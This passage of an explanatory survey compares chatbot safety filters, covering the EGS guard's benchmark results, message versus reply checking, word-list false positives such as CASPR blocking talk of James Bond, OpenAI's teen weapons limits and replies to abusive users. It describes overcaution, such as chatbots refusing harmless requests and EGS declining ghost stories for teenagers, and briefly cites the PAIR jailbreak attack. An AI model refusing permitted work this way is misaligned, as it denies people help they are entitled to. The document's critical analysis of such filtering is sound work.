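
Fei and colleagues compared EGS with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta that labels texts only safe or unsafe. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | EGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 45.4 | 60.8 | 89.4 |
| XSTest | 83.1 | 95.1 | 90.4 |
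| OpenAI Moderation | 73.4 | 89.0 | 87.7 |
| BeaverTails | 64.7 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| EduGuardBench | 73.2 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 83.0 | 72.4 | 95.0 |
| The team's own test set | 65.1 | 73.6 | 85.2 |

EGS has the highest score on five of the seven test sets, but some of these leads are less impressive than they look. The team's own test set came from the same process as EGS's training data. According to the paper, EduGuardBench consists of 801 harmful prompts, so a program that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

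The lead on ToxicChat also depends on Qwen3Guard's settings. Fei and colleagues report a score of 60.8 for Qwen3Guard, but its developers report 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Using the developers' loose-mode score reduces the lead from 28.6 points to 6.6. On OpenAI's benchmark, Fei and colleagues report a higher score for Qwen3Guard (89.0) than its developers do (at most 81.3). The teams may have used different parts or versions of the data.

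Llama Guard 4 is fairly easy to beat. In *RealGuard* (2026), it caught only 52.5% of harmful replies. On seven benchmarks of harmful prompts, the Qwen3Guard report gives it an average of 75.9, compared with 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard in whichever mode scored best on each benchmark. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports higher averages, 90.9 and 92.1, for two newer open classifiers.

### The lower score on XSTest

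*XSTest* (2023) matters most for a system with a word list, because it includes safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It found that several leading chatbots refused such requests, including one that wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, and attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

EGS scored 4.7 points below Qwen3Guard on XSTest. Fei and colleagues attribute the gap to a deliberate choice. They say some of the test's historical or mature questions are acceptable for adults but need more care with children, so appropriate caution counts as a mistake.

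This could be true, but the paper doesn't give enough evidence to tell. An F1 score also falls when a system misses harmful requests, and the paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately or list the questions EGS got wrong. The defence would be reasonable if those questions were about massacres, but age would be irrelevant if they were about blowing up balloons.

The gap between Qwen3Guard and EGS is also uncertain. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 90 for Qwen3Guard on XSTest's prompts, almost the same as EGS's 90.4.

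Classifiers with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they block harmless messages. *Exstill* (2026) describes a classifier that came within a point of a mid-sized Qwen3Guard's F1 scores but flagged 9.8% of harmless test prompts, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. For a school, that difference could matter more than a few points of F1.

### Two verdicts on the same refusals

Fei and colleagues also put EGS around five chatbots, and all five then scored higher on all seven benchmarks. On one chatbot, EGS cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request, from 74.3% to 6.2%.

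The team then examined how a chatbot refused the harmful prompts in EduGuardBench. In one evaluation, the share of replies that refused, explained the risk and offered an alternative rose from 63.1% to 97.9% with EGS, while the share that didn't refuse fell from 34.7% to 2.1%. In a stricter evaluation, clear refusals made up only 32.7% of replies without EGS and 63.9% with it, and 35.6% of the replies with EGS received the worst possible safety score.

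Both evaluations show an improvement, but they label roughly a third of the replies differently. The stricter one may have misclassified helpful alternatives as compliance, or the more lenient one may have passed harmful advice because of its caring tone. People would have to read those replies to find out which.

### What the word list adds

These results don't show whether EGS needs its word list. To see what each part contributes, the team tested a chatbot with only the check on messages, only the guidance prompts, or only the check on replies. The check on messages helped most on ToxicChat, and the guidance prompts helped most against attacks. But the check on messages contains both the word list and a classifier, which the team did not test separately.

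The appendix doesn't fill this gap. The comparison of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% comes closest, but the paper gives no scores for it and no result without a list. According to the appendix, the 350 instant-block keywords overlap with the benchmarks' keywords by less than 1%, so they probably had little effect on the scores, which mostly reflect the rest of EGS.

*PLLuM* (2025) describes a similar combination for Polish chatbots. Three classifiers detect harmful, erotic and aggressive text, and a dictionary with regular expressions blocks slurs, personal data and known tricks. The whole guard had 89% precision and 95% recall on neutral prompts, and 97% precision and 92% recall on hostile ones. These results are good, but they too measure all the parts together.

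A team could easily measure the list's contribution by running the list and the classifier separately on the same labelled messages, then counting how many messages each one flags and how many both flag. These counts would give the real numbers for the table at the start of this section.

### The horror stories

When a user asked an unprotected chatbot for urban horror stories, it described several legends. With EGS, the chatbot declined, saying that such stories could cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggested talking to a trusted adult if the user felt stressed or low.

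Fei and colleagues present this as a success, and EGS was following its instructions. The router's prompt puts requests for disturbing or horror content in the same category as self-harm and suicide. The prompt for that category instructs the chatbot to explain the risks of horror and suggest lighter mysteries or adventures. The paper's examples of unsafe prompts also include a request for a ghost story so scary that the pupil couldn't go to the bathroom at night.

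EGS is for pupils from kindergarten to the end of secondary school, and the example contains no sign of the user's age or of any distress. Caution makes sense for a seven-year-old at bedtime, but a sixteen-year-old who likes ghost stories, or has to write one for homework, gets a refusal and a suggestion that something may be wrong. This is over-blocking, and it falls short of the paper's aim of guiding pupils instead of simply refusing. The chatbot could have told a milder story, or the school could have set an age.

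Benchmark scores for EGS would not reveal this problem if the labels follow the same policy, because refusing a ghost story labelled "unsafe" would count as correct. The paper's unsafe examples also include a pupil who wants help with an essay about someone who discovers that they are already dead. A school should read the examples as well as the scores before using such a system.

### Checking the message, the reply or both

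EGS checks both the pupil's message and the chatbot's reply, as Xu and colleagues' classifier did for BlenderBot. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), Hu, Park and colleagues tested whether both checks are worthwhile. Microsoft annotators wrote 1,250 prompts involving sex, hate, violence or self-harm, some of them harmless. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one without an external filter, and people labelled the prompts and replies. The researchers then worked out what users would have seen if Microsoft's commercial filter had checked the messages, the replies or both.

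An outcome counted as useful if the user saw a harmless, relevant reply. A refusal could count if it responded to what the user had asked.

| Where the filter acted | Useful outcomes | Harmful replies shown | Messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| On the message | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| On the reply | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| On both | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% |
| On the reply, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

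Checking only the reply preserved far more useful outcomes because the chatbots already handled most harmful prompts well. Only 37 of 618 such prompts led to a harmful reply. A filter on the user's message blocks harmful prompts before the chatbot can explain why it won't help.

Much of the 38-point gap comes from the definition of usefulness, which counts a thoughtful refusal as a success and a fixed block message as a failure. The two checks differed much less in how often they blocked harmless prompts, which was 3.3% of all messages for the check on messages and 2.1% for the check on replies. A builder who is content to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal has less reason to prefer checking replies.

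Checking both the message and the reply is another "either" rule, so the same arithmetic applies. Of the 46 harmful replies, the message check missed 16 and the reply check missed 30. If the errors were independent, about 10 would have passed both checks. In fact 12 did, so the misses overlapped only slightly more than independence would predict, though the numbers are small.

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,654 ToxicChat messages, new replies from GPT-5, a different filter and automatic labels. Checking only the reply still gave useful outcomes more often than checking both the message and the reply (92.6% against 83.2%), but it showed harmful replies more often (0.62% against 0.19%).

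Because these test sets contain far more harmful messages than ordinary traffic, the researchers also replayed 150,454 real messages from a live product. Switching from both checks to the reply check alone would have blocked about 38 fewer harmless messages and shown about 2 more harmful replies. These figures also come from automatic labels, because privacy rules kept people from reading the messages.

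Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harmful replies are. Hu and colleagues suggest setting a limit on harmful replies and choosing the most useful design that stays within it. With a limit of 2% on their main test set, a builder would have to check messages despite the loss of useful outcomes. Agents that can act also need a check before they do so, because blocking a reply doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made.

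### Blocking a reply or rewriting it

In the last row of the table, the program tried to repair a flagged reply. Small classifiers classified the message as needing a refusal or a safe rewrite, and a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote the new text. The filter then checked the new text, and the program blocked it if the filter flagged it.

The filter flagged 120 replies. The program replaced 117 with new ones, all of which people judged safe and relevant, and blocked the other three. Choosing whether to refuse or rewrite, then writing the text, took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with nearly 14 seconds when larger language models made the choice. Neither figure includes the time to generate the original reply or run the filter checks.

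Rewriting didn't reduce the number of harmful replies shown. The same 30 reached users with and without it, because rewriting can't fix replies the filter doesn't flag. It does repair the filter's false positives and give users something better than a block.

Some new replies were also worse than the ones they replaced. When one user claimed that Hindus were unintelligent, the chatbot wrote a detailed rebuttal, but the filter flagged it and the program substituted a shorter refusal that cited a policy against stereotypes. The reviewers also found rewritten replies to messages related to self-harm that left out the original's helpline information. Hu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A rule could prevent it by requiring the new reply to keep any helpline number in the original.

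## Off-purpose messages and what the agent says when a rule fires

A message is *off-purpose* when it asks a chatbot for something its builder doesn't want it to handle. For a shopping chatbot, the polite question "Should I worry about this rash?" is off-purpose, while the rude "Where's my damn parcel?" is a question it was built to answer. A builder who uses the same rule for off-purpose and offensive messages will either scold the customer asking about the rash or turn away the one asking about the parcel.

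### Why a subject is harder to list than swearing

A word list can catch most swearing because people who swear mostly use the same few words. It is harder to list the words people use to raise a subject. A customer can ask for medical advice by writing "My chest has felt tight since I started the new tablets", and none of those words is used only in medicine. "Tablets" is also one of the most common words in a computer shop. Adding "chest" to the list would catch this message, but it would also block messages from customers who want a chest of drawers.

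Trained classifiers can also struggle with subjects, as BlenderBot's topic classifier did with sex and relationships.

A builder can instead describe the subject in sentences and have a model apply that description. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces safety policies written this way, as prompts for OpenAI's open safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard. A shop's policy could let its chatbot say what a skin cream contains but not advise on a rash. A word list can't separate the two, because customers use much the same words for both questions.

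### CASPR and James Bond

*CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a socialbot from the University of Texas at Dallas that entered the fourth Alexa Prize contest. The contest required socialbots to filter out offensive messages and potentially sensitive ones about alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, violence and society, a topic that would cover most conversations if taken literally.

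The team compiled a long list of phrases for these subjects, but the filter soon proved too strict. CASPR frustrated users who mentioned James Bond by refusing to continue, because "bond" is a financial term. The team then worked mainly on loosening the filter.

In one of its repairs, the program finds names in the message, such as film titles, and joins the words of each name into a single unit before comparing the message with the list. "Have you seen James Bond" becomes "have", "you", "seen" and "James Bond". None of these units is "bond", so the rule doesn't fire. "Should I buy a government bond" contains no such name, so the rule still fires.

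This only works if the program recognises the name. The team's own recognisers found 63% of the film titles in a test set and 61% of the actors' names. Amazon's general recogniser may have found some of the rest. The team's search also accepted partial matches, where only half the words of a title had to match. If the filter did the same, "bond" could match a two-word title that contains it, and a real question about investing would get through.

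Another repair was a list of exceptions the team collected from earlier conversations. It included "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food". An exception for "share" lets users share a story, but it also lets through "Which share should I buy?" unless another rule catches it.

The team also trained a classifier to tell factual questions from open-ended ones, and CASPR treated all factual questions as harmless. This makes sense for religion, where "When was this cathedral built?" is much safer than "Is God real?" It makes less sense for medicine, where a wrong answer to a factual question like "How many sleeping pills can I take?" could be dangerous. A more careful version would exempt factual questions only on subjects where facts are safer than opinions.

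### OpenAI's limits for teenagers

OpenAI has done the opposite with questions about weapons. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is working to apply stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18 "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent".

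ChatGPT already refused to help anyone plan violence and limited help that could lead teenagers to weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). Under the new limits, teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm violence and get help talking to a trusted adult. OpenAI expected to start introducing the changes within weeks.

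*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate limit covering past mass attacks. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained the weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Users can still ask how an attack affected the victims or how to spot warning signs.

The teenage limit applies regardless of the user's apparent intent, but it does depend on age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users get the teenage version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The limit covers a kind of information, not particular words, so a trained model presumably determines which answers are too practical.

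The main argument for ignoring intent is that people can lie about it. If a rule allows exceptions for good reasons, someone planning an attack can get an answer by saying the question is for a novel. Real intent is also hard to detect, and OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognise warning signs reliably.

The main argument against a rule that ignores context is the number of harmless questions it blocks. Suppose teenagers ask 100,000 practical questions about weapons, and 20 come from people planning harm. A model that uses context might block 14 of those 20 and wrongly block 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 questions. The rule would block all 100,000. It would stop 6 more dangerous questions than the model, but also about 99,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 16,500 for each additional dangerous question. The harmless questions could come from young hunters, competitive shooters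 and students writing about the First World War.

How much this matters depends partly on what a teenager can find elsewhere. If a quick web search gives the answer, a refusal barely inconveniences the young hunter, but it also does little to stop an attacker. The limit is most useful where a chatbot offers more than a search engine, for example by adapting instructions to a particular alarm system and answering follow-up questions. It is therefore easier to justify refusing to help defeat security systems than refusing to explain how a hunting rifle works. OpenAI's phrase "practical information" could cover both.

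OpenAI says ChatGPT can also learn to read context. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published six months before the new limits, describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical and political talk of violence from dangerous talk. OpenAI has also tested "safety summaries", part of its work on risks that only become clear over time. It reports that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that attention to context needn't spoil ordinary conversation, although it doesn't measure how many dangerous users the system finds.

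The age estimate also produces false positives. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets the stricter limits until they prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often this happens.

### Choosing what to say

When a rule fires, the chatbot still has to reply. It can refuse, change the subject, ask why the user sent the message, express sympathy, object, or point the user to help. A reply that suits an insult may be useless for an off-purpose question.

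Telling the customer with the rash "I can't help with that" is honest but leaves them no better off. Changing the subject to this week's offers would seem callous. Asking why they want to know could help, since they may only be looking for an unscented soap. The best reply is probably to say that the shop can't give medical advice and suggest a pharmacist. Some chatbots already had replies of this kind, such as MILABOT's scripted answer to requests for music and EGS's guided refusals.

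When a user is in distress, a chatbot can alert someone else as well as point the user to help. ChatGPT can notify parents who have linked their account to their child's. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published a test of more than 4,000 prompts on teenage accounts. The institute reported that newly linked parents received no alerts about its test conversations involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI disputed the findings and said that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to EconoTimes.

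Insults need a different response. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports that more than 10% of conversations with one Alexa Prize socialbot contained offensive language. About 30% of BlenderBot 3 users were hostile or tried to trick it. Both were public experiments that invited people to play with a chatbot, so the share is probably lower for a chatbot that tracks parcels.

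Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked many crowd workers to rate how appropriately chatbots had answered abuse. Polite refusals scored well with everyone. Ratings of some other replies depended on the rater's age and on how severe the abuse was. These are onlookers' judgments and don't show whether a reply stops the abuse.

### What stopped users from offending again

In a more direct test, Chirpy Cardinal's developers at Stanford tried eight strategies for replying to offensive messages during the socialbot's first Alexa Prize contest. They measured how often users were offensive again later in the conversation. The bot used these replies when a message matched a list of offensive phrases. If users only criticised the bot, for example by saying it wasn't very smart, it apologised instead.

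Li and colleagues then ran a larger study with an Alexa Prize chatbot from 23 May to 23 August 2020. They collected 13,276 conversations in which users said something offensive. The chatbot used one strategy throughout each conversation, choosing at random from several scripted replies.

The researchers wanted few false alarms, so they hand-picked the 500 most common plainly offensive messages and wrote patterns for messages that ended in one of them. This trigger had 91.7% precision and 64.4% recall. To count repeat offences, they used a broader list with 82.6% precision and 100% recall.

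The table gives the share of conversations in which the user offended again. In both studies, the "sympathy" reply expressed sympathy with the user's wish to discuss the subject, not with the insult.

| Reply | First test | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Polite refusal with the user's name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Polite refusal and a new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Polite refusal with the name and a new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
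| Asking why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, with the name | 63.8% | 94.7% |
| Objection and a new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Sympathy and a new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |

In the larger study, changing the topic halved the share of users who offended again. A polite refusal alone stopped almost no one, although raters in 2019 had liked similar replies best.

The share of repeat offenders actually understates the benefit, because users who got a new topic also stayed longer and had more chances to offend. Let $p$ be the share who offended again, $n$ the average number of turns before they did, and $e$ the average number of remaining turns for everyone else. The rate of repeat offences per turn, counting only up to the first one, is

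$$h = \frac{p}{p\,n + (1-p)\,e}$$

After a polite refusal alone, $p$ was 0.918, $n$ was 1.01 and $e$ was 1.08, so $h$ is about 0.90. Nearly everyone offended again on the next turn, and the few who didn't soon left. With a new topic, $p$ was 0.466, $n$ was 7.32 and $e$ was 13.5, so $h$ is about 0.04. The broader list's false positives also make the new topic look worse, because longer conversations contain more harmless messages that the list can flag.

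The first test doesn't support this conclusion, however, because adding a new topic to a plain refusal made no clear difference there (58.3% against 55.4%). The results for refusals without a new topic changed most between the studies, from 55.4% to 91.8%. Perhaps the chatbot followed up these refusals differently, or the researchers counted repeat offences differently. The larger study has far more data, with about 1,700 conversations for each of these two replies, but the size of the effect may depend on such details.

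Using the user's name seems to help when the chatbot also offers a new topic, and this combination had the lowest rate in both tests. But the chatbot could use a name only if the user had given one, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative anyway. This may be why Li and colleagues present sympathy with a new topic as their best strategy, even though its rate was 43%, compared with 40.6% for the name with a new topic.

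The evidence for sympathy is weaker than the evidence for a new topic. Sympathy lowered repeat offences by about 3.5 percentage points compared with a polite refusal with a new topic. This difference is significant by the usual test, but not by a stricter one that allows for the number of comparisons. The published margins of error also match one standard error, so they are about half as wide as a usual 95% interval. Still, sympathy did better in the first test too, so it probably helps a little.

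In the larger study, the researchers hoped that asking users why they had sent an offensive message would make them reflect, but users responded by repeating themselves. Asking why may work much better for an off-purpose question, because a customer asking about a rash, for example, has no reason to provoke the chatbot.

Li and colleagues also worry about the strategies that work. More than half of the offensive messages were sexual, and Alexa has a female voice by default. If the chatbot politely moves on to music, users may learn that such remarks have no consequences. But in their data, objecting to the remark before offering a new topic led to almost the same share of repeat offences as politely avoiding it (47.1% against 46.6%). A builder can therefore have the chatbot object with little or no measurable increase in repeat offences.

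### When a canned reply enters the history

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a rule sends a canned reply, that reply usually becomes part of the model's input on the next turn, although the model didn't write it.

Suppose a customer asks a computer shop's chatbot, "Which tablets are good for drawing?" The word "tablets" matches a medical word list, so the chatbot mistakenly replies that it can't give medical advice. The customer answers, "I meant for my daughter's birthday." If the program keeps the canned reply in the history, the model may treat the conversation as medical and refuse again. If the program deletes both the question and the canned reply, the remaining history mentions a birthday but not tablets, and the chatbot has to ask what the customer wants.

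A better design would probably keep the customer's question and add a note for the model that a word rule fired, perhaps wrongly. This resembles telling an agent when code has blocked one of its actions.

The history can also trigger the rule again. If the filter checks the whole conversation on every turn, it will keep finding "tablets", and one false positive will block everything that follows. Checking only the latest message avoids this but misses risks that build up gradually. One compromise is to check only the latest message against the word list and use a trained classifier on the whole conversation.

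Canned replies can also set off the filter. For example, "I can't discuss suicide, but this helpline can" contains "suicide", which is on many word lists. Basu and colleagues wanted CASPR to ease tension with jokes, and they hand-picked 272 clean children's jokes so that the filter wouldn't classify them as sensitive. CASPR told one only after several offensive messages in a row.

A chatbot can also end the conversation. Under OpenAI's October 2026 plans, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The studies of insults don't show whether this is wise, since somebody who swears at a speaker poses a very different risk. But a false positive does more harm when it ends the chat than when it leads to a refusal. A novelist whose chat is ended has to start again instead of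 explaining the plot, and may lose access to the account if it keeps happening.
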